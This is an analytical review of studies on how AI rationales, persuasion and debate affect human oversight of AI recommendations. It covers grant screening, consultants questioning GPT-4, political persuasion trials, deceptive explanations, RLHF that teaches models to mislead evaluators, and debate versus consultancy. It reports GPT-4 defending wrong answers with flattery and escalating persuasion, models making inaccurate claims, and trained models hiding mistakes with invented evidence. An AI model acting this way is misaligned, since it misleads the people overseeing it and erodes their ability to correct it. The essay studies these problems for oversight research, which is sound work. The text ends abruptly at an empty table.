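*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) studied the first round of review for MIT Solve's Global Health Equity Challenge, in which screeners apply fixed criteria to decide whether an application deserves a fuller review. The study used 48 applications and 228 screeners. It counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, so some of them may have known little about health. The other 156 were community screeners.

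GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each application and named the criteria that a failing application missed. One group of decisions had no AI help, another had the recommendation alone, and a third had the recommendation with a written rationale. Lane and colleagues call these rationales "narratives", but nothing in the description suggests that they told stories. Lane and colleagues also warn that the rationales don't show how GPT-4 reached its recommendation, so a rationale could be convincing without being faithful.

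Each screener worked under two of the three conditions, chosen at random, on randomly chosen applications. Random assignment makes it unlikely that cautious screeners ended up working with the AI more often, which could have made their caution look like an effect of its advice. Researchers can also compare each person's decisions under the two conditions, although someone who has just read several rationales may go on trusting the AI when it no longer gives them. The screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each and 63 per application.

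### Agreement, wrong rejections and justified overrides

The 2026 version of the paper compares each decision with the verdict of four experts. It concludes that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, while recommendations with rationales did not, according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026).

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's article about the paper, gives figures for how often screeners agreed with GPT-4. Those who never saw its recommendations agreed 54% of the time, and those who saw them agreed roughly 75% of the time, with or without rationales. The first figure is low, since two people who passed or failed applications by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. To see how it could arise, suppose GPT-4 matched the experts on 70% of applications and unaided screeners matched them on 60%.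 If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree with each other on

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.54$$

of applications. Seeing the recommendation then removed 21 of the remaining 46 points of disagreement. Screeners therefore gave way in nearly half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

Wright reports that rationales raised agreement more than recommendations alone did. The two accounts are compatible if the extra agreement was small overall and came mostly from rejections, where Wright says the effect was strongest.

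Okoone reports that when screeners follow more of the AI's rejections, they reject more weak applications but also wrongly reject substantially more good ones. Wrong rejections are usually the more serious mistake in a first round, because later reviewers can catch a weak application that got through but never see a good one that a screener rejected. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* repeats a *Computerworld* report that screeners also went along with GPT-4 when it approved ideas that the experts thought poor.

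If most of GPT-4's rejections were right, following more of them should have made screeners more accurate, but their measured accuracy didn't improve. As in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, any improvement may have been too small to detect. Otherwise, either about half of GPT-4's rejections were wrong, or the rationales made screeners especially likely to follow the wrong ones. Only the last possibility would mean that rationales made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Neither Wright nor Okoone reports the rates needed to tell which explanation is correct.

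The 2026 paper also reports that rationales reduce "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly overrules the AI. In a passage that Wright quotes, it attributes this to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". That would support the last two claims in the case against story-shaped explanations, that people check less and therefore accept more errors. But a fall in productive overrides isn't enough to establish that screeners check less, because anyone who follows advice more often will overrule it less often, however much they check.

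The four experts' verdicts are a weaker standard than the diagnoses in the experiments on moles. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of an idea can be hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice. The study is also limited by having only 48 applications. If GPT-4 wrongly rejected six of them, for example, the results on wrong rejections would depend heavily on how convincing those six rationales happened to be, no matter how many people read them.

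### How the paper's conclusions changed

All three versions describe the same number of screeners and applications, but they emphasise different results.

| Version | Main conclusion | Supporting results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Rationales have more influence on matters of opinion | Screeners followed GPT-4 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons |
| 2025 | Reasons meant to help oversight increase reliance, an "oversight paradox" | Both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening, and rationales added no further improvement |
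| 2026 | Recommendations alone improve decisions, but recommendations with rationales do not | Rationales led to more wrong rejections and fewer justified overrides |

The 2024 version focused on whether screeners agreed with GPT-4, and described creative evaluation as a task without one correct answer. By 2025 the researchers were also using in-depth expert evaluations of the applications, so they could examine whether screeners had been wise to agree. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that AI help made screeners 19% more likely to agree with the recommendations. The working-paper abstract, reprinted on the blog Ethical Psychology, gives the increase as 19 percentage points, which fits Okoone's figures better.

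The change between 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain. In the earlier version, screeners who saw rationales did better than screeners without AI, but in the later one they apparently did not. Wright and Okoone give no reason. The researchers may have changed the expert benchmark or the analysis, or the results could be almost the same but reported differently. Suppose unaided screeners were right 60% of the time, those with rationales 63% and those with recommendations alone 66%, and that differences below 5 points could be due to chance. One version could report that both AI groups scored higher, and another that only the group with recommendations alone improved reliably. Both would be accurate, but the data would not show that recommendations alone were better than recommendations with rationales.

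The 2025 and 2026 versions both report that rationales made screeners follow GPT-4 more but did not improve results beyond those from the recommendation alone. That finding is a better basis for conclusions about oversight than the stronger claim that rationales cancelled the benefit.

### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

The 2024 version separated objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, from subjective ones, which call for personal judgement. In the grant case, whether last year's report arrived late is objective, and whether the workshop's courses are worth funding is subjective. Rationales made no difference when GPT-4 failed an application on objective criteria. The extra 12 percentage points of agreement came from subjective criteria. Experts and community screeners reacted similarly.

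One likely reason is that opinions take longer to check than facts. If GPT-4 wrote that an application left out its budget, a screener could open the file and see. But checking a claim that a project was unlikely to appeal to the people it was meant for would require weighing the whole proposal, and accepting GPT-4's ready-made reason would save a lot of work. Greater agreement on such questions isn't necessarily a mistake, since GPT-4's assessment may sometimes have been better than the screener's.

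Lane and colleagues also recorded screeners' mouse activity and treated more clicks as a sign of closer engagement with the AI's recommendation. When GPT-4 failed an application on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. The rationale may have given them something to check. Lane and colleagues note that screeners who already wanted to disagree may instead have been looking for material to justify doing so.

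The pattern reversed on subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues found that when reviewers engaged more closely with a rejection, they tended to agree with it more, particularly when the recommendation came without reasons. Perhaps people who look hard for a weakness in an early-stage proposal nearly always find one, which makes the rejection seem justified. If so, telling overseers to look more closely would help them catch factual errors but might make them too ready to accept harsh opinions.

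The mouse data can't establish cause and effect, because screeners chose how much to click. An experimenter could address this by requiring a random half of them to open certain documents before deciding. Clicking on a recommendation also isn't the same as checking it. A grant officer might click through the system's reasons several times without opening the notes to the budget.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

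MIT Solve has also used an AI tool to screen applications in its ordinary work, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how staff checked the results. The tool estimated each application's chance of passing and sorted applications into pass, fail and a middle group for human review. Staff audited 80 of the applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff failed. In the other two, it had failed an application that staff passed, but they later decided that the tool had been right about one of them.

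The tool wrongly failed only one of the 80 applications, and reviewers thought that one would not have reached the semi-finals anyway. This record is better than the experiment suggests, partly because the tool sent doubtful cases to people, whereas in the experiment GPT-4 had to recommend passing or failing every application. The reversed verdict also shows that human judgements are an imperfect benchmark.

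The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. When the tool and the reviewers both failed an application, the reviewers thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was wrong 53% of the time. Many of these mistakes concerned how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. Reviewers judged 63% of the tool's written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve decided it wasn't ready to send any.

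Given these figures, checking the reasons for a recommendation may not be enough to judge it. An officer who finds a false claim in a rationale has good grounds to investigate, but would often be wrong to reverse the decision on that basis alone. Reversing every rejection with a faulty reason would let through many weak applications. But if officers learn that faulty reasons usually accompany sound decisions, they may stop treating a faulty reason as a warning.

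### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

An overseer who doubts an AI system's recommendation can check the evidence or ask the system to defend it. Asking is easier, but the answer comes from the same source as the recommendation. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and four colleagues, reports what happened when employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, asked an AI system to defend its recommendations. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*.

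The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined how GPT-4 replied when consultants asked it to clarify or justify its suggestions, or objected to them. Walsh says that 72 consultants tried to validate its output in this way, while Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes a study of 244 consultants. Most likely, 244 did the task and 72 of them questioned GPT-4. The number of prompts supports this, since it averages about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72, which would be a lot for one business case. If this is right, about seven in ten consultants never questioned GPT-4 in the conversation, though some may have checked its work elsewhere.

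Randazzo and colleagues sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did |
| --- | --- |
| Credibility | Showed its calculations, apologised for errors while treating them as minor, or blamed the user for not supplying data |
| Logic | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its original conclusion |
| Emotion | Praised the consultant's assessment, echoed their wording and wrote "we" as if they were partners |

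The researchers found that GPT-4's replies escalated as consultants challenged it. After a first challenge, it added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. When a consultant pressed further, it apologised, flattered and gave assurances about its effort, but kept the conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mixture of all three appeals. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* says that GPT-4 also produced large amounts of unrequested analysis, which could overwhelm users and lead them to abandon their own expert judgement.

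For the grant officer, this is a different danger from the one in the original story. Suppose the officer notices the gap between £6,000 and £24,000, which is the right objection, and asks the system about it. If the system answers with three paragraphs about the workshop's shortage of money, the officer may feel that the question has been dealt with and never open the notes. A story or rationale could therefore lead to fewer useful checks even when people still object, if they take their objections to the system that wrote it.

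### When it is reasonable to defend an answer

The study's categories are so broad that almost any helpful reply would fit at least one. A colleague who answered a challenge honestly would probably also give figures, show the calculation and admit a small mistake. Counting these tactics describes how GPT-4 wrote, but to tell a misleading defence from a justified one, researchers would have to sort the replies by whether the original answer was right.

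Walsh reports that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong. How worrying this is depends on whether it defended right answers any more often. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right and that it stands by 90% of the right ones when challenged. If it also stands by 90% of the wrong ones, its defence is worthless as evidence, and the chance that a defended answer is right remains 75%. If it stands by only 30% of the wrong ones, the chance becomes

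$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3} = 0.90$$

and asking was worthwhile. A model that gave way to every challenge would be no more informative than one that never did. Since language models already tend to agree with their users, training them to concede more often could replace one problem with the other.

The escalation is also open to doubt. Consultants decided when to challenge GPT-4 and when to stop, and those who kept going may have been those who got the least satisfactory first answers. Longer conversations also contain more replies in which a new tactic could appear. A cleaner test would choose at random which answers to challenge, use the same challenge each time, and compare the replies that followed.

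Walsh also doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds. Randazzo told Walsh that a user may be persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. That is plausible, but without a count of wrong recommendations accepted after a challenge, the study is much stronger evidence about GPT-4's behaviour than about people's.

The findings about GPT-4's behaviour may also be out of date. The consultants' data appear to come from an experiment that BCG reported in 2023, with more than 750 consultants and several of the same researchers. Companies have since changed how they train their models, and newer models may admit errors more readily or defend them more skilfully. The MIT Solve experiment also used GPT-4, but its findings will probably stay relevant for longer because it measured how people respond to a written rationale, and newer models write at least as fluently.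 They are also more accurate, however, so following them is more sensible and overseers have fewer mistakes to practise on.

Consultants in 2023 had good reason to take GPT-4 seriously. In BCG's experiment, about 90% of participants did better with its help on another task, inventing new products. Someone who has just seen a system do well at one kind of work may reasonably expect it to be right about the next.

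### Real work and story form

Most laboratory experiments use short cases with known answers, and participants have little reason to care about them. MIT Solve's screeners read applications from real organisations, with the usual gaps and ambiguities, and 72 of the screeners had some connection with the programme. The consultants were professionals doing a task like their normal work, although the company was invented. These conditions make it harder to dismiss over-reliance as carelessness by people paid a few pounds to complete an online survey.

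Neither study tested the effect of presenting an explanation as a story. MIT Solve's screeners saw either a rationale or none, so the experiment measured the effect of giving reasons at all. In the consultant study, the persuasive replies consisted of figures, apologies and praise, and the researchers did not compare them with another kind of text.

The MIT Solve finding closest to story form appears in the 2025 conference abstract. Lane and colleagues report that screeners' agreement with GPT-4 depended on how persuasive its rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria. They suggest that people use coherence as a shortcut, as jurors do in the story model. But an application that is bad in every respect will tend to receive consistently bad reviews, and screeners would reject it regardless of the rationale. To separate the effect of consistency from that of application quality,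 researchers would need to vary the consistency of the rationales for the same application.

Applications like these would also be good for comparing reasons in story order with the same reasons grouped by topic, because a health project usually has a history of trials, setbacks and changes of plan.

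## Experiments with AI systems instructed or trained to persuade

In the consultant study, GPT-4 defended its answers although nobody had told it to persuade anyone. Other researchers have instructed AI systems to persuade people, or trained them in ways that reward persuasion, and measured how far people's views moved. In the largest of these trials, models instructed to tell stories were no more persuasive than models simply instructed to be persuasive, while models instructed to supply facts were about a quarter more persuasive.

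### Stories against facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with language models by text. Each model had to win support for an assigned position, such as that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Each conversation used one of eight instructions, chosen at random, so differences in results between instructions are good evidence that the instructions caused them. The table compares each strategy with the plain instruction. The claim counts are averages per conversation, and the ranges cover four rounds of data collection.

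| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain instruction (points) | Checkable claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8–22 |
| Free choice | Mix any of the other strategies | +1.37 | 3–12 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate | +1.26 | 4–13 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 3–12 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | −0.02 | 2–7 |
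| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 | 1–2 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | 1–2 |
| Plain instruction | "Be as persuasive as you can" | 0 | 2–4 |

The plain instruction moved support by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and the information instruction by 10.6. The estimate for storytelling has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so any advantage over the plain instruction was small.

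These were more fully stories than most "narrative" AI explanations are. Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to begin with someone they had recently spoken to online, add emotional details, include conflict and resolution, and work in facts. The models presumably made these people up, and participants may have found the anecdotes less convincing than a story by someone who had lived through the events.

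Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of facts explains much of the pattern. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. In the first three rounds, the information instruction produced about six more claims per conversation than the storytelling instruction. At 0.30 points each, that predicts an advantage of about 1.8 points, and the actual advantage was between 1.7 and 2.1. The 0.30 comes from the same data, though, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Appeals to what other people think also fit this explanation badly. In the last round, conversations using them averaged 12 claims, compared with 4 under the plain instruction, but were slightly less persuasive.

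Unlike Krause and Rucker's phone advertisements, the strategies differed in content as well as form, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of telling a story. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether they had enjoyed the conversation, learned from it, heard strong arguments and felt understood, but didn't measure transportation. It is therefore unclear whether the stories failed to absorb people or absorbed them without persuading them.

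An overseer usually reads an explanation instead of discussing it. In two of the experiments, some participants only read a 200-word message from the model, which changed their views about two-thirds as much as a conversation did. A month later, GPT-4o's messages and conversations had almost equal effects, at 3.0 and 3.2 points respectively.

### How AI and human persuaders differ

AI systems don't seem to rely on stories unless asked to. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, had 62 students request an argumentative essay from ChatGPT. About half the essays concerned robots that care for elderly people, and all but six of those opened with a clause like "As populations age worldwide". Most then gave four paragraphs of argument and a conclusion. These essays offered causes but no characters or events, so they resemble the short, dry rationales that overseers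 usually read. The study had no control group, so it provides little evidence of how persuasive the essays were.

Bai, Willer and colleagues ran three surveys in which people read policy messages written by AI or by humans, without knowing which. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that the AI and human messages were about equally persuasive. Readers credited the human messages with narrative and personal experience, and the AI messages with logic and clear facts. These are self-reports, and people can be wrong about what convinced them.

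Unlike those readers, an overseer knows the text comes from an AI system, and knowing this may make the overseer less guarded. Walsh also describes experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, who showed people arguments against their own views. Everyone read the same text, but those who believed AI had written it were more open to the arguments, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. An officer who sees the grant system this way might not read its explanation as an attempt to persuade.

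Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against people with strong incentives to win, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models, which had the information instruction, moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

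The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. Since length and speed changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

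Stories didn't help the human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the persuaders chose their own approach and the result doesn't separate stories from the other two methods.

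Facts also worked when the aim was to change behaviour. In one test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and a model instructed to explain what donations achieve raised it by about 21 pence. The test had no storytelling condition, so it doesn't contradict earlier research that found stories influence intentions more than statistics do.

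Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue back. If so, an AI system could reduce counterarguing without telling a story, by giving more reasons than anyone can consider. But five to ten months later, the models had kept 14% of their original effect and the human persuaders 5%, which counts against this explanation because persuasion that bypasses careful thought usually fades faster.

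### More claims and more false claims

The information instruction also made models less accurate. The comparison of strategies used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate under the information instruction and 78% under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

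Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and that 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average system in the experiments made between five and six claims, with 16%, or about one, inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be more a side effect of making so many claims than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever a lie would be more convincing, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

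People are bad at noticing these errors. In the trial against debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05) to whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

Spot checks would do better than intuition. If 30% of the claims in an explanation are false, an officer who checks three of them at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one false claim. As with MIT Solve's tool, though, a false claim doesn't always mean the recommendation is wrong.

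### Explanations for wrong answers

Political persuasion trials measure how far an AI system can move opinion, but most don't involve a right answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used news headlines that were either true or false. Its 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, with half of the labels wrong, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of the participants saw only the label, while the others also saw a short reason for it.

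GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports a wrong label. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true because the organisation was launching a national bus tour. Like most AI explanations, these were prose rationales, not stories.

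*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, it reports that a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. The figures for true headlines may be too large, because the analysis included interaction terms, which have to be added to the estimates for false headlines to give the full effect. If −1.72 and −0.72 are interaction terms, the actual drops were about 1.0 and 0.4 points.

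The explanations therefore made wrong labels more convincing, even though participants had already committed to their own ratings. Xu and colleagues' results suggested that committing to an answer first might protect people from an AI system's mistakes, but any such protection is incomplete.

The papers' best-known claim is that deceptive explanations persuade better than honest ones. Ratings of true headlines changed by 0.40 points more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, and ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more. But these differences may partly reflect people's initial ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. If most people begin closer to the truth than to the error, deceptive explanations will produce larger changes even when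 they are no better written. A fairer test would compare honest and deceptive explanations for headlines that people had initially rated exactly 3.

Danry and colleagues also examined whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that an explanation's truth would guarantee that the label is right. The bus tour explanation is invalid because an organisation can plan a tour without announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza". Participants believed false headlines an estimated 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. Validity had no clear effect on belief in true headlines. The researchers conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them.

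This advice is harder to apply to a grant application. No honest reason for predicting that the workshop's courses will stop could guarantee it, so an officer who rejected every invalid explanation would reject all of them. A valid explanation can also have false premises. For example, "the budget covers only a quarter of the coordinator's pay, and no other money is available" would support the recommendation well, but the second half is false, and the officer would have to check the notes to find that out.

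Other qualities that might seem protective didn't help much. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better at withstanding deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

The 2024 version also includes a second experiment with trivia, but at least one of its printed examples is wrong. It labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so participants who believed that explanation were right. The 2025 version reports only the experiment with headlines.

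### Changing an opinion and winning an approval

A change in belief doesn't always change a decision. If an explanation raises an officer's estimate that a recommendation to reject is right from 20% to 33%, the officer will probably still overrule it. A rise of the same size, from 45% to 58%, could reverse the decision. In the trial against debaters, AI moved average support by about 13 points, and 48% of the people who had opposed a position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for human persuaders. Changes of this size can therefore alter many decisions, but mainly those of people who were already close to switching.

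An overseer's errors are more like false beliefs than political opinions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) studies false beliefs and examines whether models can mislead people as effectively as they can correct them. Experiments on people's choices come closer still to an overseer's errors. In one by Sabour and colleagues, described by Raffini and colleagues, 233 people discussed financial or emotional problems with an AI system. Systems with a hidden aim moved people towards harmful choices more often than a neutral assistant did, even without special psychological tactics.

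An AI system can also win approval without changing anyone's mind. An officer with sixty files might doubt a recommendation but still accept it because the explanation gives no obvious reason to object. Someone who reads an argument about carbon emissions can think about it for months, and most of the effect will wear off in that time. The officer's approval takes effect immediately, so doubts a month later don't help a rejected applicant.

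### Training that rewards convincing mistakes

Approval matters for another reason: developers use it to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. The aim is to make answers better, but the score depends on what people approve. Suppose a model is right a proportion *p* of the time, and people approve a proportion *H* of its right answers and *F* of its wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

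$$A = pH + (1-p)F$$

A model can raise its approval rate, *A*, by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If it is right half the time and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, *A* is 60%. Being right 60% of the time would raise *A* to 64%, while persuading people to approve half of its wrong answers would raise it to 65%. The worse people are at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less a model can raise its approval rate by being right more often.

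*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, was an early demonstration of this problem. Nobody told the models to mislead. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Training on human approval made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle errors about cause and effect. The grant story has the same faults, but here they came from the training and appeared without a story.

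The time limit matters, because people with an hour to check each answer would probably have approved fewer mistakes. But an officer with many applications to review also has limited time, as do many of the people whose judgements developers use for training.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Both models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the model had no incentive to improve its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Their approval was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, since it hardly changed when the model improved but rose when the model got no better.

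In the later comparison of persuasion strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately rewarded persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's view. Another model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open-source models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it had less effect on persuasion and no clear effect on accuracy.

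The researchers also trained the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. This didn't make the models more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points. So training on persuasive material doesn't always make a model less truthful.

The change was bigger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The two versions were about the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI has not published the details, so nobody outside the company can tell whether training on human approval was responsible.

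These later results concern political claims, where a persuader can often find true facts for either side. A system that advises a grant officer has fewer honest ways to defend a wrong recommendation, because a sound and complete account of the application would expose the mistake. If its developer trained it on officers' approvals, training would reward it most for explanations that hide such mistakes. Training it on later outcomes, such as whether the courses ran for the full year, would remove that incentive. But Wen and colleagues' results suggest that its explanations might then be too poor to convince officers even when its advice was right.

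## Experiments with debate and consultancy

If training on officers' approval teaches an AI system to hide its mistakes, one possible remedy is to give a second system a reason to expose them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, the consultant. In the main comparisons of four studies with human judges, published between 2023 and 2026, judges were 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. But the consultants in all four studies argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and researchers disagree about whether debate would have as large an advantage over a more realistic consultant.

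### How the two protocols work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed the version that most later studies adapt. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they weren't allowed to read. Each question came with two possible answers, one of them right. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, and the software highlighted real quotations so that the judge could trust them. A debate went like this:

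1. The judge read the question and said how likely each answer was.
2. Two debaters, each assigned one of the answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge commented or asked questions and gave new probabilities.
4. The judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round, in which each debater replied in turn.

The judge's score depended on *p*, the final probability they gave to the right answer, and *t*, the number of times they chose to continue:

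$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

A judge who assigns 50% probability to the right answer and stops immediately scores −1. Assigning it 90% scores −0.15 and 10% scores −3.3, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

Consultancy follows the same steps with one expert, the consultant, who may write twice as much per round. The consultant must argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

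A grant officer who reads one system's justification and perhaps asks it a question is in much the same position as these judges. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is taking part in a consultancy. But a judge who doubts a consultant can only ask the consultant, while the officer can also open the application, which is a large advantage.

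### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to defend

Irving and his co-authors hoped that debate would make honesty the best strategy. A debater who lies gives the opponent something to expose. If refuting a lie is easier than defending one, telling the truth should be the better way to win, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful. In the original proposal, judges would automatically vote against anyone they caught lying.

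The grant story is a good case for this hope, because an opponent could refute the story by quoting the note about the charity. The officer wouldn't have to suspect anything or know where to look.

Other lies are harder to disprove. In debates about physics problems in 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say with confidence which step had failed. Michael and colleagues didn't find this to be much of a problem in their own debates, where quotations from a short text could usually settle a dispute. In the grant story, the claim that nobody will stay long on such low pay is the one difficult case, because no document in the file could refute it.

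### From no effect to a ten-point advantage

In the first two experiments, published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges arguments for two answers to a reading question. One experiment also included a round of rebuttals. The arguments did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest two reasons. The debaters knew the exchange would end after one refutation at most, so they had less to fear from making weak claims. The judges could also skim the passage for 90 seconds, which may have taught them more than the debaters did.

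Michael and colleagues removed both limits in 2023. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took part as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and the debaters changed over the months.

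The average score was −1.24 after consultancies and −0.89 after debates. The consultancy average was worse than a judge would have scored by answering 50% at the start, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for no more than about 0.2 of it. Judges in consultancies picked the right answer three times in four, but some were so confident in wrong answers that, even without the penalty, the judges' probabilities scored no better on average than answering 50%.

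When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, compared with only 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI experts more convincing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

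Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because consultants improved most at defending wrong answers, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. In a smaller test with people, less persuasive debaters also led to less accurate judgements. If this holds generally, training a system to convince officers would be dangerous when it advises them without an opponent and useful when it has one. But later work found a weaker effect on tasks other than reading.

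### Were the judges charmed, or did they lack evidence?

The case against story-shaped explanations depends on the claim that readers stop raising objections. Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether judges go wrong in this way. Judges made 161 wrong decisions, in 22% of the consultancies and 12% of the debates. The researchers read the transcript and the judge's written reasons for each one and noted one or more contributing causes.

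| What went wrong | Share of consultancy errors | Share of debate errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
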